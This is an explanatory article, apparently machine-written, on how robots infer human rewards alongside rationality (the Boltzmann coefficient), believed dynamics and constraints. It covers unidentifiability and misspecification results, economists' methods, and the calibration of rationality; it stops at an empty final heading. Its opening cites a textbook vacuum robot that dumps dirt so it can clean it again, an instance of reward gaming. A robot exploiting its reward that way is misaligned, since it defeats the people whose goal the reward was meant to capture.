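# Learning from people when their rationality, the dynamics and the safety constraints are uncertain as well as the reward

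## What a robot must assume about a person in order to learn from them

Reward learning is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning that estimate what a person wants from what the person does, instead of pursuing a goal written by a programmer. The motive is that people write such goals badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. A robot that learns from people doesn't need anyone to find the right formula, but it must make assumptions about how carefully a person acts, what they expect their actions to lead to, and which actions they regard as off limits. Behaviour is evidence of what a person wants only in combination with such assumptions. An error in them carries over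 into the robot's estimate of what the person values, with nothing to indicate that it is an error.

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step in an uncertain world. For example, a person might be crossing a tiled floor on which one tile is wet. The *state* s is the tile where they stand, and an *action* a is a step in some direction. The *dynamics*, written T, give the probability of each next state after an action; on a slippery floor, a step might carry the person one tile further than they intended. A *reward function* assigns a numerical score to states, actions or trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and represents what the person wants. Its unknown parameters are written θ, which here could include the penalties for taking a step and for getting wet feet. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Q(s,a; θ) is the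 total reward that a person with parameters θ can expect if they take action a in state s and act well from then on, usually with later rewards discounted.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, the reverse of planning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with a branch of econometrics that works on the same problem with nearly the same equations. The largest published application they know of is a 2024 study of Google Maps, which fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

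Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the dynamics in such a model are *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data would determine them, but the goal is not identifiable without a further assumption about how goals turn into behaviour. That assumption is the *planner*, which maps a person's reward function to what they do, including their mistakes. Everything the robot concludes about θ depends on the planner. The robot's model of the person is *misspecified* if it does not contain the truth.

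### The Boltzmann choice rule

A planner that never errs is the simplest to write down, but two inconsistent choices by the same person are then enough to rule out nearly every reward function. The usual replacement is the Boltzmann choice rule:

P(a | s, θ, β) = exp(β·Q(s,a; θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β·Q(s,a′; θ))

The sum runs over all the actions available to the person, so the probabilities add to one. β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity they always take the best option. Someone who follows the rule is called Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational. If one route is worth 2 points more than another, the person takes the better route 98% of the time with β = 2, but only 62% of the time with β = 0.25. Under this rule, large mistakes are rarer than small ones, which is a good part of its appeal.

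*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a more formal argument for the Boltzmann model. It starts from a person who settles for good enough, so their expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Of all the distributions over choices that fit this description, the one that builds in no other information (the maximum-entropy distribution) is the Boltzmann distribution, with exactly one β for each ε and a lower β for a larger shortfall. Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, the person chooses perfectly but knows things the observer cannot see, so their choices look random from outside. The two interpretations give the same probabilities but have opposite implications for the robot, which should improve on an odd choice if it was a mistake but leave it alone if the person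 had an unseen reason.

The β that a robot assumes also limits how much it can learn. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β in simulated navigation tasks and measured *regret*, the reward a robot loses by acting on what it learned instead of acting optimally. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that assumes a β near zero treats the person's actions as unrelated to their wishes, so it learns nothing from them, while a robot that assumes near-perfect choice cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that predict the same best path. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes current practice as either fixing β in advance or estimating it together with θ. It replaces the single number with a list, one entry for each feature of the task, because a person may attend closely to one feature and hardly at all to another.

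Jeon and colleagues show that the rule applies to many kinds of feedback besides *demonstrations*, in which the person performs the task. To apply it, the designer specifies the options the person chose from and the robot trajectory, or spread of trajectories, that each option stands for. The options are all the trajectories the person could have performed in a demonstration, and the two trajectories on offer in a *comparison*. Pressing the off switch amounts to a comparison too, because the person chose to keep the robot where it is for the rest of the task when they could have done nothing and let it carry on. An instruction is a choice among sentences. A robot that stands still complies with "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted a motionless robot would have chosen a different sentence. A carpet without footprints is also evidence of what people want, since the people who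 lived with it must have walked around it.

A robot can combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own β, provided that the pieces are independent given the reward. The weak point is the set of options the person is assumed to have had. For a demonstration, the robot has to guess this set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. For example, if the robot wrongly assumes that the person was free to take a shortcut, it will treat the shortcut as an option they rejected.

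### The assistance game

A person who knows that a robot is learning from them may act differently as a result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called the *assistance game*. This cooperative game between a person and a robot has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, dynamics T that depend on both players' actions, a set of possible reward parameters θ with a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a distribution from which the starting state and θ are drawn, and a discount factor. Only the person sees θ at the start. At every step, both players see the state, act, and receive the same reward. The person therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the reward function has no term for teaching or learning.

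"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person does better by teaching the robot than by maximising the value of their own turn. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. At θ = 0.49, a person who thought only of their own turn would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would follow with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Under the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. A robot that took this choice as proof that the person values the two items equally would be wrong everywhere in that range except at θ = 0.5.

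Everything in this game except θ is common knowledge. Both players know the dynamics and the prior distribution over θ, the person has no false beliefs about how the world responds, and the definition does not represent forbidden actions separately. Because θ is the only private information, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the two-player problem to a single-agent planning problem in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ.

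Later papers extend the model in other ways. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values of θ, where earlier games had around ten or fewer. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the hidden quantity is still the person's objective, and both players still know the prior.

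### Four unknowns in one update

A robot that is unsure about more than the reward can use the same machinery with more unknowns in it. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, treats a person's actions as observations of something hidden inside the person. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new belief is proportional to its old belief times the probability of the action it saw. If the hidden part comprises the reward parameters θ, the rationality coefficient β, the believed dynamics T̂ and the constraints C, the update is:

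P(θ, β, T̂, C | s, a) ∝ P(θ, β, T̂, C) · exp(β·Q(s,a; θ,T̂)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s,a′; θ,T̂))

The sum now includes only the actions a′ that C allows in state s, and any action that C forbids has probability zero. Q depends on both θ and T̂, and β multiplies Q.

The real dynamics T determine where a person ends up, but the person plans with the *believed dynamics* T̂, which explain why they acted as they did. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the example of a driver who skids on an icy road. The driver's steering may have been close to perfect for the road they imagined. A robot that computes Q with the real dynamics has to conclude that the driver was careless or wanted to leave the road. The robot therefore needs T̂ to interpret the person's actions, but it still needs T to choose its own.

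Similarly, one observation may not distinguish a constraint from a penalty. A *penalty* is part of the reward, and enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. If stepping on a wet tile carries the same penalty as four ordinary steps, a careful person will go two steps out of their way to avoid it, but will walk straight across if the dry route is twenty steps longer. A *constraint* is a limit that the person does not break for any reward, so they will take the dry route however long it is. A robot that treats a constraint as a penalty will break it whenever doing so gives a higher total reward. The update above also assumes that the person never breaks a constraint, so a single step permanently eliminates every C that forbids it, even if the person took that step by accident.

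Inferring several of these unknowns together is an old idea. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) used brief walks through a grid of restaurants to compute a joint posterior (a probability distribution updated on the evidence) over the walker's preferences, beliefs, noise and short-sightedness. In one case, a noodle shop is closed and the walker takes a needlessly long route to a vegetarian café. The walker might have moved more or less at random, avoided a tempting donut shop, or wanted noodles without knowing that the noodle shop was closed.

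Many methods instead infer the reward and one other unknown. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) infers the reward along with the agent's internal model of the task, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) infers it along with constraints that a whole group of demonstrators shares. One reason to stop at two unknowns is the amount of computation. Ten candidate values for each of θ, T̂ and C make a thousand combinations, even without β, and for each one the robot has to work out what the person would have planned. Hadfield-Menell says this kind of replanning is often unacceptably slow even when only the reward is unknown.

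### One detour, four explanations

In the tiled floor example, the shortcut to the far side takes 4 steps and crosses the wet tile, while the dry route takes 6. Each step subtracts 1 point. The person takes the dry route, and for simplicity the robot treats this as a single choice between the two routes.

Suppose first that the robot is uncertain only about the reward, as in the original assistance game, and assumes that β = 2, that the person knows the floor and that nothing is forbidden. The person either minds wet tiles, which takes 4 points off the value of the shortcut, or does not. If they mind, the detour is worth −6 and the shortcut −8, so they take the detour with probability 0.98. If they do not mind, the shortcut is worth −4, so they take the detour with probability 0.02. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 98% sure that the person minds wet tiles after seeing them take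 the detour.

Now let it consider four equally likely explanations, only one of which involves minding the wet.

| Explanation | β | Value of detour | Value of shortcut to the person | Probability of detour | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Minds wet tiles (cost 4) | 2 | −6 | −8 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| (2) Does not mind; careless | 0.25 | −6 | −4 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| (3) Does not mind; wrongly thinks the shortcut is blocked and would take 8 steps | 2 | −6 | −8 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
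| (4) Does not mind; a rule forbids the shortcut | 2 | −6 | not an option | 1 | 0.30 |

The robot's confidence that the person minds wet tiles is now 29%, on the same evidence. Only carelessness has become much less likely. The other three explanations are almost equally likely, and the odds between them are roughly what they were before the robot saw the detour. On its own errands for this person, the robot should keep to the dry route under (1) and (4), but cross the wet tile under (2) and (3). Seeing the same detour again would not settle the matter, however often it happened, because (1) and (3) give it exactly the same probability.

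*Information gain* measures how much a robot can expect to learn from a query, which here means any situation or question to which the person responds. Four equally likely explanations amount to 2 bits of uncertainty, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. The information gain of a query is the expected fall in that figure, averaged over the responses the person might give:

IG(query) = E[ log₂ ( P(response | h, query) / P(response | query) ) ]

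Here h is one complete explanation, and P(response | query) is the response's probability averaged over all explanations, weighted by the robot's current belief in each. Jeon and colleagues use this quantity to decide which kind of feedback to ask for when only the reward is unknown, but the formula also applies when h includes β, T̂ and C.

Before the person moved, the expected information gain from observing their choice of route was 0.34 bits. Most of that came from the possibility that they would walk over the wet tile, which would have reduced the robot's uncertainty by 1.64 bits and put 95% of its belief on carelessness. That conclusion would have been unfair, because the four explanations leave out the ordinary case of a careful person who knows the floor and does not mind getting wet, who would also cross. The detour the person actually took reduced the uncertainty by 0.09 bits. To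 learn much more, the robot needs a query to which explanations (1), (3) and (4) predict different responses.

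## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Some ambiguity remains however long a robot observes people. It is harmless when every explanation that fits their behaviour would have the robot do the same thing, but otherwise it can lead the robot to make serious mistakes.

### The scale of the reward

Doubling every reward doubles every Q, and in the Boltzmann rule β only ever appears multiplied by Q:

exp(β·Q) = exp((β/2)·2Q)

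A person with β = 2 who loses 1 point per step and 4 per wet tile behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 who loses 2 points per step and 8 per wet tile. A robot that serves only one person can ignore the difference, since both versions rank every route in the same order. The difference matters when a robot has to weigh one person's wishes against another's, because someone who chooses consistently may care a great deal or may only be choosing carefully.

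Fixing the scale in advance removes the ambiguity. The floor example did this by setting the penalty for a step at 1 point. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require the rewards for all pairs of states and actions to be non-negative and to add up to one. Knowing the difference in value between two options also removes it. If one option is worth 2 points more than the other, and the person picks it 98% of the time, β is ln(0.98/0.02)/2, or about 2.

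Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, borrow a name for this harmless kind of ambiguity from a 2016 paper by Amin and Singh. It is *representational* unidentifiability: multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the same behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh's other category, *experimental* unidentifiability, comes from the environment in which the robot happens to watch. For example, suppose a person gains 5 points on entering a certain tile and loses 5 points on leaving it. The two cancel on every route that passes through, so nobody watching could tell that they were there. The general form is called potential shaping:

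R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Rawat and Rust explain that this does damage when the robot stores one reward for each state and action, averaged over where the action leads, because the average mixes the old dynamics into the reward. A self-driving car that learned such a reward in a city might drive well there and fail on country roads. Amin and Singh's remedy is to watch optimal behaviour under every possible dynamics, which a robot can approximate by choosing where to watch.

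### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann add an ambiguity that arises when people make mistakes. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where the planner p turns the reward function R into the person's policy, π = p(R). They make the robot's task as easy as possible by assuming it already knows the environment and the whole policy, so it has nothing left to observe. Even then, any pair that produces π fits the evidence perfectly.

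Every reward function belongs to such a pair. The proof is short: take a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that fit any behaviour at all, which they call degenerate:

- The indifferent planner always outputs π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The person takes the detour but wants nothing.
- The greedy planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else. The person loves every step of the detour and never makes a mistake.
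- The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The person hates every step and always chooses the worst.

A cautious robot might look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever reward function is true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, which limits how well this can work. If ρ is the robot's policy and Reg(ρ,R) is its regret when R is what the person wants, then for every ρ:

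max over R of Reg(ρ,R) ≥ ½ · max over ρ′ and R of Reg(ρ′,R)

Under some reward function, the robot's regret, meaning how much less its policy earns than the best policy, is at least half the largest regret possible. This follows from symmetry. Take the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, and suppose they earn 10 and −10 points, so the largest possible regret is 20. If the robot's policy earns 4 points, its regret is 6. If the person's true reward has all the signs reversed, the same policy earns −4 where the best policy earns 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets always add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more.

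When several explanations fit equally well, the simplest is usually preferred. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A typical simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of program, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

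The degenerate pairs do very well by this standard, because they need little more than a program for the policy. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, since running its planner on its reward gives the policy. A sensible pair also has to record where the person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains the prices people would pay, but not how much of each price is a mistake.

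Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs come within a fixed number of bits of the simplest pair, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair does not. They support the conjecture with qualitative evidence, such as cultural differences in what people regard as rational and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits the person's behaviour, then so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and the planner pursues the opposite of what they want. This second pair takes only a few more bits to describe. A simplicity prior therefore gives a robot little reason to conclude that a person wants dry feet and gets them, rather than that the person wants wet feet and always fails.

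### Ways around the argument

The most obvious weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their claim is false in some languages, for example one that abbreviates the sensible pair to a single "0". They restrict it to "reasonable" languages, which can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. But this weakness is little help to a robot's designer, because writing a language in which the sensible pair is short would already require knowing a great deal about which pair is sensible.

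Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length leaves the indifferent planner as simple as before, since it only has to run the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

One could also look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here. If a program played Alice's hand, someone reading its code might be able to tell which estimate of the hands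 it used, but only if they already knew what its variables stood for. For a human Alice, they would need to know what the activity in her brain stands for.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose building in *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation could establish. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions. The Boltzmann rule is one example of a normative assumption. Another is that the person's biases carry over from tasks where the robot already knows the reward, which would let it learn the planner from those tasks.

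Kim and colleagues show how weak such an assumption can be. The designer states only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward, without describing how people choose. The robot then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Further demonstrators can only shrink this set. But the designer has to get the limits from something other than the behaviour. Constant reward functions also always stay in the set, because nobody can do badly under them, so Kim and colleagues need additional criteria to exclude them.

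The robot can't rule out the degenerate pairs by asking the person questions. Speaking is also something people do, so π already covers whatever the person would say, and the degenerate pairs reproduce those answers as exactly as they reproduce the person's other actions. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that people's own view of their rationality could settle the matter. The order of the questions can change what people say about their values. When Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice in a 1974 experiment, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational.

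Under the theorem, then, answers count as more behaviour. They are still useful because interpreting them relies on a different assumption, that people mostly mean what they say, which may hold where the assumption about their movements fails. If the robot asks why someone took the detour, they might say that they hate wet feet, that something blocks the shortcut, or that a rule forbids it. Each answer supports a different explanation, whereas the detour alone left all three almost equally plausible. But a person who misunderstands their own motives will also mislead the robot in words, and further questions cannot prove that they understand those motives correctly.

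### Beliefs that look like wishes

A robot that knows exactly how the person chooses can still confuse what they believe with what they want. Someone who plans with the believed dynamics T̂ gives an action the value

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·Σₛ′ T̂(s′|s,a)·V(s′)

where V(s′) is how much they expect to gain from state s′ onwards. Their behaviour depends only on Q. Suppose that the robot attributes different beliefs to them, T̂′. It can obtain exactly the same Q, and so exactly the same behaviour, by also attributing to them the reward

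R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·Σₛ′ [T̂(s′|s,a) − T̂′(s′|s,a)]·V(s′)

The robot's error about the person's beliefs becomes an error in the reward it infers. On the tiled floor, the person who wrongly thinks the shortcut takes 8 steps expects to lose 4 points more than they really would. A robot that assumes the person knows the floor attributes those 4 points to a dislike of wet tiles. It will then avoid wet tiles on that person's behalf, even after the person has discovered the mistake and started walking across them.

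A policy contains far fewer independent numbers than the rewards and beliefs that could explain it. On a floor of 100 tiles with four possible moves from each, a policy consists of 300 independent probabilities. Specifying a reward for every tile and move takes 400 numbers, and specifying unrestricted beliefs about where each move leads takes another 39,600.

The same trade can help a robot that knows the reward to estimate a person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. It is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With this reward fixed and some restrictions on the form of beliefs, Anderson and colleagues could estimate how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chance of winning. They attributed the players' poor choices to distorted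 beliefs.

### Constraints that look like penalties

A constraint can also pass for part of the reward. To see why, it helps to write planning as a linear programme, as Kim and colleagues do. Let d(s,a) be how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less. Total reward is then proportional to r·d, the sum of r(s,a)·d(s,a) over all states and actions, and the dynamics determine which values of d are possible. Now let c(s,a) be 1 for a step onto a wet tile and 0 for anything else, and suppose that the person will accept at most b such steps:

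maximise r·d subject to c·d ≤ b

The Lagrangian form of this problem drops the limit and charges for each wet step instead, at a price λ ≥ 0:

maximise (r − λc)·d + λb

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect any choice. Because the problem is linear, there is always some λ for which the constrained person's best behaviour is also a best behaviour in the second problem, perhaps tied with others. In that environment, someone who has a limit but doesn't dislike wet tiles can therefore act exactly like someone who has no limit but loses λ points for each wet step.

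On the tiled floor, where a rule forbids the shortcut and the detour is 2 steps longer, any penalty above 2 points reproduces the behaviour of a person who always follows the rule. If the detour were 20 steps longer, the penalty would have to be above 20 points to reproduce the same behaviour. Watching people in several environments can therefore help the robot tell constraints from penalties, but only up to the largest saving it has seen them refuse. A person who won't break the rule to save 20 steps might still break it to save 50.

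Occasional lapses can also help distinguish a penalty from a constraint, because a Boltzmann-rational person will sometimes take the shortcut despite a penalty but never when a constraint forbids it. With β = 2 and a penalty of 4, they would take it about once in 56 trips. With a penalty of 10, the rate falls to about once in nine million, too rare for any realistic amount of observation to distinguish the penalty from a constraint.

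### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters which errors make the learned reward function wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked when a robot that has unlimited data but assumes the wrong planner is still certain to learn a reward function equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same best policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

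| What the robot gets wrong | If it assumes perfect choice | If it assumes Boltzmann-rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| How noisy the person is (β) | No guarantee | Ranks all policies correctly |
| The form of the noise, when the best actions are still the likeliest | No guarantee | Finds the best policies |
| How much the person discounts the future | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| The dynamics the person plans with | No guarantee | No guarantee |

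A wrong β does no harm here because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. A robot that assumes half the true β, for example, infers twice the true reward. Fixing the scale removes this ambiguity between β and reward, but it also makes the assumed β matter. Suppose the robot knows that a step costs 1 point and sees the person take the detour 98% of the time. It infers a penalty of about 4 for the wet tile if it assumes β = 2, but about 6 if it assumes β = 1.

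The second row covers a wide range of mistakes, but not systematic ones. If a person usually takes the worse of two actions in some situation, the guarantee no longer holds.

Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that slightly wrong dynamics or a slightly wrong discount factor can, in the worst case, lead to a quite different reward function. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the error. In 2022 they had presumed that such small errors would lead to a similar reward function.

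An example shows how a small error can have such a large effect. Suppose that people slip on a wet tile with probability 1%, and add to the reward function a bonus of 9,900 points for slipping and a penalty of 100 points for not slipping. These cancel on average, so they have no effect on behaviour. If the real probability is 1.1%, however, the same bonus and penalty add an average of 10 points per crossing, which is more than a person loses by taking the detour. A robot that assumes 1% cannot distinguish a person with these extra rewards from one without them, although the two would behave very differently on the real floor.

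Few people have rewards like that, and a robot could rule them out in advance. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward function is still included. Their theorems concern what a robot can be sure of and do not show how large its errors usually are.

They also proved that no continuous planner, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees a nearly correct reward function when the robot's estimate of the person's policy is slightly off. With β = 2, someone who values the dry route 0.001 points above the wet one takes it 50.05% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.95% of the time. A robot that mistakes one for the other ranks the routes backwards. The mistake loses only 0.001 points here, but the distance measure ignores scale, so it treats this as the largest possible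 error.

### How economists identify preferences

Economists face the same ambiguities in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to infer people's preferences from series of decisions. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the real probabilities. They can then estimate those probabilities from data and set T̂ equal to T. They also often treat the discount factor as known, and they give the reward function a form with only a few unknown parameters.

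An alternative to restricting the form of the reward is to choose an *anchor action* in each state, whose reward the economist claims to know. With the scale of the noise set to one, the choice probabilities give the differences between values:

ln[ P(a|s) / P(a′|s) ] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

The known rewards determine the value of each anchor action, and the differences in value between actions then give the value of every other action. Subtracting the expected future part of each value leaves the immediate reward. Lee and colleagues used such an anchor in a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments, assuming that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on. Economists can also do without an anchor by watching the same person in two environments whose dynamics differ enough.

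Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". If the assumed rewards are wrong, the model can fit the observed choices perfectly and still give wrong predictions about new situations. Their example is a reward function that scores each action by the logarithm of how often people choose it. This function always fits, for much the same reason as Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for whatever the person does.

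The assumption of rational expectations is also hard to defend in general, as the tennis players show. Methods that learn directly from observed transitions, without modelling the dynamics, still depend on the assumption that people expect what actually happens. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on how to infer the rewards of people who plan imperfectly, or on how to tell poor planning from false beliefs.

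Economists often test their models on changed circumstances, a habit that much of robotics lacks. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin, who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. Such a test can rule out many reward functions that fit only the original data, but not the pair (−p, −R), which makes the same predictions as (p, R) in every experiment.

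## Estimating how reliably a person chooses

A robot can learn β and the reward from the same choices, but it usually learns about the reward first. In the tiled-floor example, suppose the person knows the floor and no rule forbids the shortcut. The robot is uncertain only about whether the person loses 0 or 4 points for stepping on a wet tile, and whether their β is 0.25 or 2. It starts by treating the four combinations as equally likely.

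| Cost of a wet tile | β | Probability of detour | Belief after one detour | Belief after two detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | less than 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The first detour raises the robot's belief in the higher cost from 0.5 to 0.80 but leaves the two values of β equally likely. A careful person (β = 2) takes the detour 98% of the time if they mind the wet and 2% if they do not, while a careless person (β = 0.25) takes it 62% and 38% of the time, so both average 50%. The second detour raises the belief in the higher cost to 0.90 and the belief in β = 2 to 0.65, because careful people repeat their choices more often than careless ones. After five straight detours, the robot would be 90% sure that β is 2. If the person had instead crossed the wet tile on the second trip, the robot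 would be 93% sure that β is 0.25 and would again consider the two costs equally likely.

The robot can separate β from the reward here only because it considers just two possible penalties. If it also allowed a penalty of 18 points, a person with that penalty and β = 0.25 would also take the detour 98% of the time, so the ambiguity of scale would return. A choice between two dry routes, one two steps longer than the other, would distinguish the two cases because the robot already knows the penalty for each step.

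### Calibration on a known reward

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, turn this idea into a procedure. They give the person a reward function, ask for feedback as if it were the person's own, and choose the β that makes the responses most likely:

β̂ = the β that maximises Σ [ β·r(c) − ln Σ_c′ exp(β·r(c′)) ]

Here r is the known reward, c is the option the person chose, c′ runs over all the options they had, and the outer sum runs over the queries. For comparisons, β̂ is the value of β at which the choice rule predicts the average reward the person earned. If the two options are always 2 points apart and the person picks the better one in 18 of 20 comparisons, β̂ is ln(18/2)/2, or about 1.1. One more mistake would lower it to 0.87, and one fewer would raise it to 1.47. If the person gets all 20 right, there is no finite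 β̂, so we learn little about a careful person from very easy calibration tasks.

The procedure assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as carefully as their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that assigning someone a reward function may be difficult outside the laboratory. They say a robot could instead fit β while averaging over the rewards it considers possible, which is the approach used in the floor example.

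If a robot only needs to know which of several teachers is more reliable, it can manage without knowing the reward. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, ask every teacher about the same pair of items, one of which the robot knows to be better. If a teacher picks the worse item with probability P, then

ln(1/P − 1) = β × (the difference in value between the items)

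The difference is the same for every teacher, so the estimates rank the teachers correctly even though the scale is unknown. In 100 simulations of two teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061 after the larger one was rescaled to 1. This is a typical error of about 0.25, small enough to distinguish a good teacher from a nearly random one but too large to distinguish a β of 0.01 from one of 0.1.

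### β as confidence in the robot's model

A β from calibration may be out of date an hour later, when the person is tired or doing something else. A robot can therefore keep estimating β while it works. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small quadcopter flying through a room in which someone is walking. The robot's model assumes that the person heads straight for a known destination. After every movement, the robot updates its belief over about ten values of β:

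new belief in β ∝ old belief in β × P(movement | position, β)

For example, suppose the person is 3 metres from the destination and can move one metre forwards, backwards, left or right. Moving left makes the journey about 1.16 metres longer than moving forwards. With β = 10, the person would move left about once in 110,000 moves. With β = 0.05, they would do it a quarter of the time. A single step left therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower value by about 28,000, while a step forwards multiplies the odds in favour of the higher value by only about 4. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues let the belief drift slowly back towards an even spread, so that old evidence counts for less and the robot can recover its confidence.

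The robot then predicts where the person will go by applying the choice rule step by step for each β and averaging the results. The predictions form a narrow corridor to the destination when β is high and spread out in all directions when it is low. The quadcopter's planner rejects any point on its path where the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 1%, so the quadcopter has to keep further away when the predictions are spread out.

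Fisac and colleagues interpret β as the robot's confidence in its model. In one of their tests, a person steps around a coffee spill that the robot's model does not include, so the person's sensible movement looks irrational to the robot. The robot can infer from a low β only that its model is currently predicting badly. That is enough to avoid a collision, but a robot that is learning what the person wants also needs to find out why the predictions are bad.

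The tests used 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated quadcopter flying around each recording. Fisac and colleagues compared the changing estimate of β with two fixed values, 0.05 and 10. When the person walked straight to a known destination, all three methods were about equally safe and fast. With the coffee spill, the robot that kept estimating β stayed further from the person than the others and reached its destination sooner. When the person turned back towards a destination the robot did not know about, the robot that kept estimating β was several seconds faster than the others and about as safe. The recorded people could not react to the quadcopter. The two fixed values were also extremes, so the tests do not show whether a well-chosen fixed β would have done as well.

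The same update can estimate β and the reward parameters together. In the test with the unknown destination, the robot was also unsure which of the known destinations the person was heading for. Because β was not fixed at a high value, the robot could lower it when none of these destinations explained the movement, instead of becoming certain of the one that fitted least badly.

### Why overestimating β is worse

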